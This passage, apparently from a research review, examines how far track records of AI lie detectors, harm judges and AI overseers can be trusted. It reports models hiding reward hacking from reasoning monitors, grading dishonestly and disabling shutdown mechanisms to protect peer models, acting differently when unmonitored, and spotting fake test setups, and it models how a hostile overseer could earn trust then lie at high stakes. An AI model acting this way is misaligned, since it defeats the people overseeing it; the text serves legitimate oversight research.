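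Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured the president that all was well, but it also described its rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. An author who writes a liar's dialogue is not trying to fool the reader, so a detector that did not flag the response might be correct.

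Instructions may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept claiming to be Qwen even after they invited it to stop role-playing. They think it probably believed the claim. If so, a test that labelled its answers as lies would penalise a detector for correctly classifying them as honest.

They considered several ways around these problems and found none sufficient. The most tempting option, using a model's written reasoning as the answer key, labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it out, even though a written plan to deceive someone leaves little doubt. Catching unwritten deception would therefore count as a false alarm, and a detector that only recognised talk of deception would get a perfect score.

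Model organisms with verified beliefs partly answer the argument Smith and colleagues made in November 2025. Cooney and colleagues designed their organisms seven months later with that argument in mind. They had surveyed seven earlier families of organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many of those earlier organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. For example, the ordinary version of that model falsely reported having a hidden objective.

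Cooney and colleagues point out that requiring verified lies unavoidably limits what a test can cover. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so every verified lie is one that some method can already expose, at least in some setting. The test can therefore never include the most dangerous lies, which are those that no current method can expose.

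The detectors might still work against strategic deception. Smith and colleagues say that a detector trained on simple cases might generalise, as has happened elsewhere in machine learning, but they argue that nobody could tell whether it had. With zero verified strategic deceptions to test on, the formula for clean records gives an upper bound of 100% on the miss rate. The losses that Cooney and colleagues measured between prompted and trained lies are a reason to doubt that generalisation will be easy.

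Real incidents may eventually supply better cases. Smith and colleagues are hopeful about studying AI agents because an agent, unlike a chatbot, can act in ways that contradict its words. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report from AISI as an example of a model manipulating real people to advance its objectives. Investigators would still have to show that the model understood what it was doing, but they would at least have evidence of how it behaved when nobody had asked it to role-play.

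### When written reasoning stops being informative

The reasoning judge scored best of the four detectors on both prompted and trained lies, but it depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) describes written reasoning as a unique opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave, while warning that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. Training that discourages a model from mentioning misbehaviour can reduce this opportunity.

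Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google was penalising a model for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty was supposed to depend only on the model's work, but Google accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning too. A model can reduce such a penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

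Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run used a penalty that could depend on the model's reasoning. Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the work became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The first run's penalty is therefore the most likely cause of the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

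Suppose a judge flags every shortcut that the reasoning mentions and nothing else. The same judge would have caught 88.8% of shortcuts at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, the judge would have flagged about 89 out of every 100 shortcuts at the start and about 80 out of a corresponding 126 at the end. A company that watched only the number of flags would have thought the model was improving slightly when it was getting worse.

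Google could see the problem because it could also spot shortcuts by examining the finished work. Lies about a model's beliefs or intentions often leave nothing comparable to examine. If a company trusts only the reasoning judge to detect such lies, it could take a long time to notice a fall in the judge's hit rate.

Written reasoning may also become less informative without any accident. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening in the new models AISI tests before release. Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at leaving things out of it when told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the changes came faster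 than they expected.

The tests in which models left things out relied on explicit instructions, so they measure what models can do rather than how often they do it in ordinary use, but they still weaken the case for applying a judge's old scores to a new model. Cooney and colleagues did not ask any of their models to hide lies from the judge, and the judge might have scored much lower than 0.82 on a model that could. A company can check each new model for this by giving it tasks with a tempting shortcut that is visible in the finished work, then counting how many of the shortcuts it took appear in its reasoning.

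## AI judges of harmful output under changed conditions

Detecting whether an AI system lied requires working out what the system believed. Judging whether its output is harmful looks easier, because people can read the same text and check the verdict. Researchers use LLM judges for this mostly when they test jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge marks as harmful, is the standard measure of how well an attack works or how well a model resists it.

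### How agreement becomes a track record

To validate a judge, researchers collect a fixed set of responses, ask people to label each one, and count how often the judge gives the same label:

agreement = responses that the judge and the people label alike / all responses

*DoubtProbe* (2026) had three experts label 400 responses to harmless requests and treated the majority label as correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with that label 89.6% of the time and GPT-4o 89.2%, a difference of about two responses. The main experiments then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge such responses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used 600 labelled examples and had people re-examine every disagreement without seeing the earlier label. Its panel of three evaluators agreed with people 89.0% of the time.

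After validation, a judge may grade many thousands of responses that nobody labels. Its only track record is then the agreement figure from validation, which readers tend to assume still applies.

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced a standard set of 510 harmful behaviours and a judge to recognise them. They warned that judges come under pressure as people develop attacks and defences, so they also tested candidate judges on unusual text, such as harmless paragraphs and answers to a different harmful request.

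### How far accuracy fell

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal, tested whether judges' records hold up when conditions change. The researchers took 100 behaviours from HarmBench and collected responses from four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They made the requests in five ways, including asking directly. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Four judges from 2024 then classified the responses.

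For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The judges did little better on average. (The paper gives their average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another.) Their performance varied with each of three conditions:

- **Type of attack.** On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, so moving its threshold would not have helped much.
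- **Model being judged.** When the requests were direct, the HarmBench judge was right 58% of the time about one model, Gemma 27B, and 45% of the time about Llama 3.1 8B.
- **Subject matter.** Accuracy differed between categories of harm and between individual behaviours.

The gap between 58% and 45% could partly be noise. Some combinations of model and attack had only 105 labelled responses, so their scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points from chance alone. The low overall average is much more certain.

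The HarmBench judge had done far better in other studies. *JailbreakBench* (2024) tested it on 200 jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless examples while choosing its own judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested it on two other sets of labelled responses.

| Responses judged | Accuracy of the HarmBench judge |
|---|---|
| Mu's first set, 400 responses | 88.3% |
| JailbreakBench's set, 300 responses | 78.3% |
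| Direct requests to Gemma 27B | 58% |
| Direct requests to Llama 3.1 8B | 45% |

The choice of responses probably explains much of the difference. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which removed nearly all the plain refusals. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 900 plain refusals but only 55 of 100 other responses. Its accuracy is 95.5% overall and 55% without the refusals. Both figures are correct, but the second matters more to someone who wants to know whether an attack worked.

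However, judges sometimes do well on difficult cases. Mu's second set contained no refusals, and the best of six evaluation methods, JADES, judged 95.2% of its 330 responses correctly. A judge that never flagged anything would have scored 78%. JADES also came first on the other set, with 92.3%, and the six methods ranked in much the same order on both. This is evidence that a good record can carry over to new responses. JADES's developers made one of the sets, but JADES also led on the one made by the developers of another method.

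Mu ran five of the six methods on the same recent model, while the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were older. The studies may also have defined "harmful" differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted instructions as harmful even if they would not work in practice, as long as the model was trying to comply. *AI Security Leaderboard* required technical answers to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess. A judge built for one definition will lose accuracy under another even if it reads every response correctly. The near-chance scores are therefore a reason to be cautious about applying old records to new conditions, but they are a poor estimate of how accurate today's judges are.

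### Other changes that affect judges

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the policy that judges were applying without changing its meaning. This reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the reversals that occur when a judge repeats a case under the same wording. Between 18% and 43% of all reversals were on unambiguous cases.

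*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. It measured consistency without human labels, so it is better evidence of where judges disagree than of which judges are right.

Rankings of newer judges also change from one test to another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges, including several released in early 2026, on how they rated the quality of answers rather than their harmfulness. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on a benchmark of human preferences and 20th on one with objectively correct answers. DeepSeek V3.2 went from third to 13th. Some of these changes are noise, because judges next to each other in the preference ranking were less than a point apart on average.

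The Judge Reliability Harness, software that Dev and colleagues built at the RAND Corporation, lets a company test a judge for such weaknesses before relying on it. The harness creates variants of labelled items. Some reformat, paraphrase, lengthen or exactly copy the item, which should leave the verdict unchanged. Others reverse the correct label, for instance by making an acceptable response break the rules. The harness can also add violations to records of an AI agent's work, or remove them.

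On HarmBench items, the four judges averaged 68% on exact copies, 77% on longer versions, 72% on paraphrases, and between 50% and 62% on three layout tests. Changing the layout therefore lowered their average by at most 18 points. On student essays, they averaged 37.5% on exact copies, about the same as on most of the layout tests, so layout was probably not the main problem there.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both 81% accurate in the agent tests, but they made different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 16 acceptable records, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two violations and wrongly flagged four acceptable records. With so few cases, these differences could be luck, but a company worried about missed violations would want to investigate them before choosing a judge. The best panel of three judges scored 91%, the same as the best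 single judges, so combining judges did not help here.

### Agreement without correctness

If human labels are expensive, it is tempting to trust a verdict when several judges agree on it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this idea with a measure of agreement based on entropy, which is highest when the judges are evenly split. If a share p of the judges call a response harmful, the score is

agreement score = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

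With four judges, a unanimous verdict has an agreement score of 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and an even split 0. The researchers averaged this score for each of the 100 behaviours and compared it with the judges' accuracy. Agreement did not reliably indicate correctness. On several behaviours the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

The judges also tended to fail on the same responses. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. If its errors had been unrelated to theirs, the second figure would have stayed near 54%. Judges can share errors on other tasks too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges all gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 language questions.

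Some researchers nevertheless treat agreement among judges as the correct answer. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used the majority vote of seven judges. The judges' agreement was low, about 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To get clearer labels, the researchers kept only responses that every judge called safe or at least five called harmful. A new judge scored against these labels could do very well by repeating the panel's mistakes, and it would not be tested on the responses that split the panel most evenly.

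### An easier set of behaviours

The main remedy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is ReliableBench, a benchmark limited to behaviours that are easier to judge. The researchers ranked the 100 behaviours by the judges' average accuracy and kept the top 41, on which accuracy averaged 70%. Part of the improvement is probably luck, because the researchers averaged the same accuracy figures they had used to choose the behaviours.

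ReliableBench makes comparisons between attacks or models more trustworthy for the behaviours it covers, but it leaves out the other 59. If every behaviour counts equally, the judges' accuracy on those 59 averaged between 41% and 48%, depending on which overall average is right, which is worse than guessing. A model could become more dangerous on any of these behaviours without changing its ReliableBench score. The omitted behaviours may include subtler harms, which the researchers expect to be harder to judge than explicit violence.

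A companion set, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges agreed with people, so a company can use it to test whether a new judge has the same weaknesses. A company choosing an overseer would learn more from this set than from ReliableBench, which would give cleaner results for comparing two models.

The researchers also correct the attack success rate by multiplying it by the share of flags that people confirmed. The correction matters because tests usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attack that produces 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of counting as a success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. The correction accounts only for false alarms. People did not label the responses that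 the first judge had passed, so the study does not measure how much harm that judge missed.

### A blind spot behind a high average

Newer judges can agree closely with reference grades and still share a serious fault. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to grade what AI agents had done with email, calendars and files. The scale ran from 0 (no harm) to 6 (an escalating chain of harmful actions), and level 4 meant the effects had reached another person or a shared resource. The reference grades came from a program that read the agents' actions and the attacker's stated goal.

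The three judges graded 188 episodes, half of them harmless. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 with one another and 0.92 when the program's grades were included. Individual judges matched the program's grade exactly in 86% to 97% of episodes. But all three graded every level-6 episode as level 4.

This failure barely affected the averages because only three of the 188 episodes were at level 6. A judge that got those three wrong and everything else right would match the program 98.4% of the time. The measure of agreement also penalizes a two-level mistake less than a larger one. When all three judges make the same mistake, their agreement with one another goes up. Five of the seven levels occurred in the sample, so if each of those five had counted equally, none of these judges could have averaged more than 80%.

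Three episodes are too few to show how often the judges would miss such chains. A judge that recognised 63% of them would still miss three in a row about 5% of the time. The judges also noticed serious harm in all three episodes, so a company that blocked everything at level 4 or above would have stopped them.

The blind spot may have come from the instructions, which asked each judge to score the "single worst outcome" that the agent had caused, whereas level 6 describes a sequence of actions. If so, a fourth judge with the same instructions would not have exposed the error. Owiredu-Ashley recommends keeping the program to detect escalating chains. A company could also plant several cases of each serious kind and report the judges' results on each kind separately.

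### How a record depends on the opponent

When someone is trying to get past an overseer, the overseer's record depends on how good that opponent is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describe this with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. The chance that the overseer wins is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

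| Opponent's rating, compared with the overseer's | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 400 points lower | 91% |
| 200 points lower | 76% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 200 points higher | 24% |
| 400 points higher | 9% |

The same overseer could therefore have a record of 91% or 9%. If a company replaces the overseen model with one rated 200 points higher, the same overseer that used to win 91% of the time will win 76%.

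Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another and estimated separate ratings for each model as overseer and as opponent. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters. In Backdoor Code, both overseers and opponents improved with general ability, but opponents improved more.

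The paper also considers using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on. This works only if every step succeeds. In a game that favours neither side, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 would reduce the chance of success from 9% to about 6%, because each step would have a 24% chance. Extra steps help when the game favours the overseer. The next table gives the estimated success rate for each game with the best number of steps, when the final opponent's general ability is 400 points above the first overseer's.

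| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games partly because a judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time, whereas a player acting at random would almost never win the others.

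These rates are extrapolations from lines fitted to the results. The models' Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. In the Backdoor Code games the models actually played, even the strongest opponents beat the weakest overseers only about half the time. The estimate of 10.0% depends on the fitted trends continuing well beyond the models tested.

In Backdoor Code, overseers also won whenever their opponents failed to produce a working backdoor, even if the overseer would not have noticed one. Stronger opponents won more often because they produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no better hidden. And because overseers saw only altered programs, an overseer that flagged everything would have won every game. A company should therefore separate the attempts that its overseer stopped from those that would have failed anyway, and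 measure false alarms on harmless work.

The games were simple, and the opponents were models from early 2025 or earlier that had been instructed to deceive. Models trained to deceive might play differently. The formula also assumes that both sides are trying to win, which may not be true of an overseer that knows the consequences of its verdict. A single rating cannot represent a blind spot that all the judges share. A panel could beat most strong opponents and still lose to a weak one that produces a kind of output they all misread.

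## Overseers that behave well until the stakes rise

An overseer may also give a wrong verdict on purpose. Some stock analysts became less accurate when their employers had the most to gain from flattering forecasts. An AI overseer might likewise judge ordinary cases well and then deliberately misjudge a case whose outcome it cares about. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, using models of advisers whose motives are unknown.

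### A friend or an enemy

A listener who knows that an adviser wants them to fail can learn nothing from the adviser's messages. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) explains that if the messages were informative, the listener would use them and the adviser would lose, so the adviser does better to make them uninformative.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, asks what happens when the listener is unsure of the adviser's motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants the listener to do well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. They deal with each other repeatedly, and each round has four steps:

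1. A new case arises, and both sides know how important it is.
2. The adviser learns the truth, then reports it or lies.
3. The listener decides how far to act on the report.
4. The truth comes out, and the listener updates the probability that the adviser is a friend.

The listener can judge the adviser only by past accuracy. A friendly adviser never lies, so a single lie exposes an enemy and ends its influence. The enemy therefore tells the truth while little is at stake and lies when it stands to gain more than its credibility is worth.

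In a simplified example, a company faces two cases, the second five times as important as the first. The truth in each case is either 0 or 1, and the company can choose any action from 0 to 1. Its loss is the squared distance between its action and the truth, multiplied by the importance of the case. A hostile overseer gains whatever the company loses, and the company thinks there is a 5% chance that its overseer is hostile.

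| Hostile overseer's plan | Gain in the first case | Gain in the second case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie in the first case | 1 | 5 × 0.5² = 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Tell the truth first, then lie | 0 | 5 × 0.95² = 4.51 | 4.51 |

The company fully trusts the first verdict because it expects even a hostile overseer to tell the truth there. If that verdict turns out to be a lie, the company ignores the overseer in the second case and chooses the midpoint, 0.5. If it was true, the company goes 95% of the way toward the second verdict.

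Waiting is clearly better for the hostile overseer. The company can work this out in advance but can't prevent it, because both kinds of overseer give the same first verdict. A hostile overseer will wait if the second case is more than about 1.5 times as important as the first. If the cases were equally important, it would lie in the first, and the company would know not to trust it in the second.

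### What a correct record can rule out

How much a correct record reduces the chance of hostility depends on how a hostile overseer would behave in ordinary cases. Suppose an honest overseer is always right, and a hostile one errs on a share e of ordinary cases. After n correct verdicts in a row,

chance of hostility = 0.05 × (1 − e)ⁿ / [0.05 × (1 − e)ⁿ + 0.95]

| Hostile overseer's error rate in ordinary cases | Chance of hostility after 50 correct verdicts | After 500 |
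|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | Practically 0 |
| 1% | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |

Fifty correct verdicts are strong evidence that an overseer isn't a clumsy adversary, but they don't help rule out one that imitates an honest overseer perfectly. The company can't use the record to determine which kind of adversary to expect. Upper bounds on the failure rate calculated from failure-free records have the same weakness, because they apply only to cases like those already scored.

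A record of honesty built when stakes are low can mislead people when stakes rise. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had pairs of participants play a twenty-round version of Sobel's game in which the fifth round was worth five times as much as any other. In the main version, a fifth of the senders were machines that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more by misleading the receiver. Roughly a quarter of these people told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, whereas standard game theory predicted about 14%. They earned more than people who used other tactics, and most receivers who had not yet seen a lie were no more cautious in the fifth round.

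The experimenters had told receivers that human senders lied about half the time overall. After four true messages, a receiver who took this to mean half the time in every round would think there was an 80% chance of facing a machine and only a 10% chance that the next message was a lie. But if the only human senders who told the truth for four rounds were the quarter who planned to lie in the fifth, the real chance of a lie was 50%. Ettinger and Jehiel could account for the results by assuming that three quarters of participants reasoned in this coarse way.

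### Honest errors as cover

Real overseers make mistakes, so their deliberate lies are harder to identify. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as company insiders and market gurus. When a prediction fails, the public can't tell whether the adviser lied or made a mistake. A dishonest adviser can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

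Suppose an honest overseer is right 90% of the time, while a hostile one is equally able but deliberately reverses 5% of its verdicts, which lowers its accuracy to 86%. If we start with a 5% chance that an overseer is hostile, one wrong verdict raises that chance to only about 7%. It would typically take about 370 scored verdicts, including about 18 deliberate reversals, before hostility looked as likely as honesty. Even then, the record would look the same as that of an honest overseer who was right 86% of the time.

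Benabou and Laroque conclude that when honesty is hard to verify, markets may need to restrict trading by insiders. This removes the reason to lie instead of relying on detecting lies. A company could similarly avoid having a model judge its own successor.

### When a reputation for honesty lasts

Wanting to keep a good reputation can also restrain a self-interested adviser. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), advisers earned money for persuading five investors to invest, even in some cases where the investors were bound to lose. Over 20 rounds, advisers often chose not to recommend investments that would have benefited only themselves, and investors were more likely to follow advisers who made fewer recommendations to invest. When advisers moved to new groups that knew their history, those who had given more bad advice had less influence.

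The stakes may explain the difference from Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment. Every round in Cooper and colleagues' game counted equally, so advisers had no single large prize to wait for.

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, model a firm that announces what it will do to customers who can see whether it has kept its word in the past. They prove that honesty guarantees the firm a good return if it cares enough about the future and customers think that circumstances sometimes leave it only one option. If customers rule this out, they may treat a promise of high quality as a sign of dishonesty. An honest firm then avoids making such promises, so customers never learn that they were wrong. An overseer could face the same problem if a company regarded every "safe" verdict as suspicious.

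An overseer has to care about the future to want a good reputation, which matters for AI systems because companies replace models often. A hostile overseer that expected to be replaced next month would have little reason to protect its reputation.

A long record can make good conduct less likely. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models sellers who can erase bad entries from their records. As a good record grows, customers trust the seller more, but a dishonest seller becomes less likely to supply high quality, because each new success adds less to its reputation. An AI overseer should therefore be unable to edit or delete its own logs.

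### What happened when judges knew the stakes

In these models, the adviser has something to gain. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges change their verdicts when told what could happen to the model they are judging. Three judges classified the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, giving 18,240 verdicts. The responses ranged from harmless answers and refusals to overtly harmful material.

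One set of instructions mentioned no consequences. The other three each added a short notice with one sentence about consequences: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent removal from service, or high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

The judges' verdicts changed most on borderline responses. One such response described which household chemicals react dangerously, but presented this as general knowledge without safety warnings. The table shows how often each judge called borderline responses to HarmBench requests unsafe.

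| Judge | No consequences | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 shifted the most, falling from 33.1% to 23.3% under the deployment notice. It was also the only judge whose reasoning Gupta and colleagues checked. They ran a keyword search on the reasoning behind 4,560 verdicts and found no mention of the consequences, so they conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not expose this bias.

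The typical effect was much smaller. The largest of 72 comparisons probably overstates the true effect, just as the top score among many judges overstates that judge's accuracy. The same judge, given the same notice, became slightly stricter on borderline responses from another collection, WildGuard, flagging 37.2% instead of 34.9%. The paper reports average shifts of −2.6 to −3.0 points across the two collections, depending on the notice, but the individual results in its appendix average only about −1.2 to −2.2 points.

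Gupta and colleagues count 58 of the 72 comparisons as lenient, but that count includes comparisons with no change. In the appendix tables, the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Twenty-one of the 46 decreases were on harmless answers or refusals, where fewer unsafe verdicts meant better accuracy. The judges leaned toward leniency overall, but this was only partly a failure to detect harm.

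The result about reasoning is less convincing. The keywords included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should have appeared by chance in some of the thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The search found none, so it may not have worked. Even a working search would have missed a judge that described the stakes in other words.

The pattern of leniency fits a general disposition better than a strategy. A judge trying to protect the other model should have been most lenient when that model faced permanent removal, but the threat of retraining increased leniency more on average. Gupta and colleagues had also expected the deployment notice to make judges stricter, because mistakes could then reach millions of people, but it made them more lenient on average. That result alone does not rule out strategy, since a judge that favoured the other model might want it deployed.

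The experiment also had no irrelevant notice for comparison. Any official-sounding text might have shifted the verdicts, even without mentioning consequences. All three judges were open-weight models first released in 2024 or early 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

### Sensitivity to context or a plan to deceive

An overseer's track record can be misleading if its verdicts change with the surrounding text, or if it changes them deliberately to achieve a goal. Only an overseer that plans to deceive will seek out the cases where a wrong verdict most helps its goal.

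There is strong evidence that AI judges can be sensitive to context. *SLMJury* (2026) found that telling Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient lowered its score by about 10 points, and telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its score by about 12. The best judges hardly changed under any of six such instructions. The two large shifts are about as large as the biggest shift on HarmBench in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, even though nothing was at stake in *SLMJury*.

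*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier score can influence a new one. It compared judges that saw an earlier score with judges that were told only that the text was a revision. This kind of comparison can separate the effect of the score from the effect of the extra text. The stakes experiment could not separate the effect of consequences from the effect of extra text.

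Evidence of deliberate misjudgment comes mainly from staged scenarios. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to do office tasks that affected another AI system. In one task, a model graded the other system's answers after reading a policy that any system scoring below a threshold would be shut down. An accurate grade would have put the other system below the threshold. Across the experiments, all eight models protected the other system in some way, such as by introducing errors into their work or disabling the shutdown mechanism, although nobody had asked them to.

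The follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, separates this behaviour from ordinary grading errors by subtracting the rate of inflated grades when no shutdown policy existed. In another scenario, it compares models that expected monitoring with models that had read that nobody was watching. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded accurately when they thought people were monitoring them but inflated the scores when they thought nobody was.

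That is closer to a plan than anything in the stakes experiment, but the comparison changed two things at once, because the instructions that mentioned monitoring also warned that evaluators who broke company policy would be retrained or replaced. In addition, the main measure was whether the model carried out the shutdown, not whether it graded accurately.

A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, found the same general pattern in five models, though some rates differed greatly from the original study's. It also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the employee about as much, so the behaviour does not seem to be loyalty to other AI systems. It may reflect a wider reluctance to cause harm, which would be a less sinister motive but would make the grades just as wrong.

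In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged that it was breaking instructions and gave a justification. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that behavior varied across the four models it tested. Some overrode the shutdown decision, some refused to take part and some complied fully.

There is therefore good evidence that AI judges behave differently depending on context, and some evidence that models will knowingly misreport in staged settings. None of these experiments gave a model the chance to build a good record over many cases and then exploit it, as Sobel's enemy does. An AI overseer could do this without remembering earlier cases, by judging ordinary cases honestly and lying only when it recognised an important one.

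### Tests that an overseer can't recognise

Gupta and colleagues suggest blind evaluation, in which the judge is not told what depends on its verdict. This would remove one source of bias and make it harder for a hostile overseer to save its misbehavior for high-stakes cases. Blind evaluation works only if the case itself does not reveal the stakes. An overseer reviewing a new model's safety tests could probably guess what its verdict would be used for.

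A company can also show an overseer the same cases with different notices and compare the verdicts. It should repeat some cases unchanged to measure how often verdicts vary by chance. If a tenth of verdicts change by chance, the company needs about 900 cases to reliably detect an average shift of three points. Changing the notice in other ways can help distinguish sensitivity to context from a plan to protect the model under review.

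| Change | If the overseer is reacting to context | If it is protecting the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Add an official but irrelevant notice | Verdicts may shift | No shift |
| Make high scores lead to shutdown and low scores to survival | Leniency probably continues | The overseer becomes harsh |
| State that nobody will check the verdict | Verdicts may shift in either direction | More leniency, if it believes the statement |

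A planner that recognised the experiment could behave well throughout. The company therefore needs some important test cases that the overseer can't tell from real ones. It could plant cases with known answers among the overseer's ordinary work, using the same format, tools and level of detail.

Suppose a hostile overseer recognises 90% of planted cases as tests and lies in every important case it believes is real, so it fails the other 10%. If an honest overseer would pass every test, 50 passes in a row reduce the chance of hostility from 5% to 0.03%, as in the first row of the earlier table. But if one clue reveals every test, the hostile overseer will pass them all and the chance will stay at 5%. A hostile overseer will also pass most tests if it is waiting for a rarer opportunity than any the company has imitated.

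Convincing tests are hard to build. In the follow-up by Potter's group, some agents had access to what looked like a very large file containing another model's weights. In 16 runs, the agents inspected the file and found that it was almost all zeros, and in two of those they also found the script that faked its size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour, but they recommend fully realistic environments because models are getting better at detecting simulations.

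An overseer that recognizes a test may also have reason to hide this. Similarly, in Bils, Judd and Smith's (2024) model of espionage, a spy avoids using secret information for a while so that the target will think the spy knows nothing and act more openly. An overseer's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it did not notice one.

A company can avoid the need for a convincing fake by auditing real decisions. It can select important cases at random, record the overseer's verdict, and have independent investigators establish the answer before anyone acts. This works only if the overseer can't tell which cases the company will audit. Audits are slow and expensive, and they require investigators who can find the answer without relying on the overseer. They are also limited to decisions that recur, because a hostile overseer could pass every audit and then lie about a decision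 that the company makes only once.

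## Turning track records into trust weights

Audits and planted cases give a company a record for each of its overseers, but the overseers will still disagree about new cases. The company can count every verdict equally, follow the overseer with the best record, or choose something in between. A trust weight is how much one overseer's verdict counts when the company combines several verdicts.

### The best weights for independent overseers

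Suppose each overseer gives a yes-or-no verdict and is right with probability p. Suppose also that the overseers err independently, that the company knows each p, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that the best weight is then

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

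The company adds up the weights on each side and goes with the larger total. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the overseer is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. An overseer that guesses has a weight of ln 1 = 0. If all overseers are equally accurate, their weights are equal. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which studies how to combine answers from several language models, proves that a simple majority is the best rule in that case.

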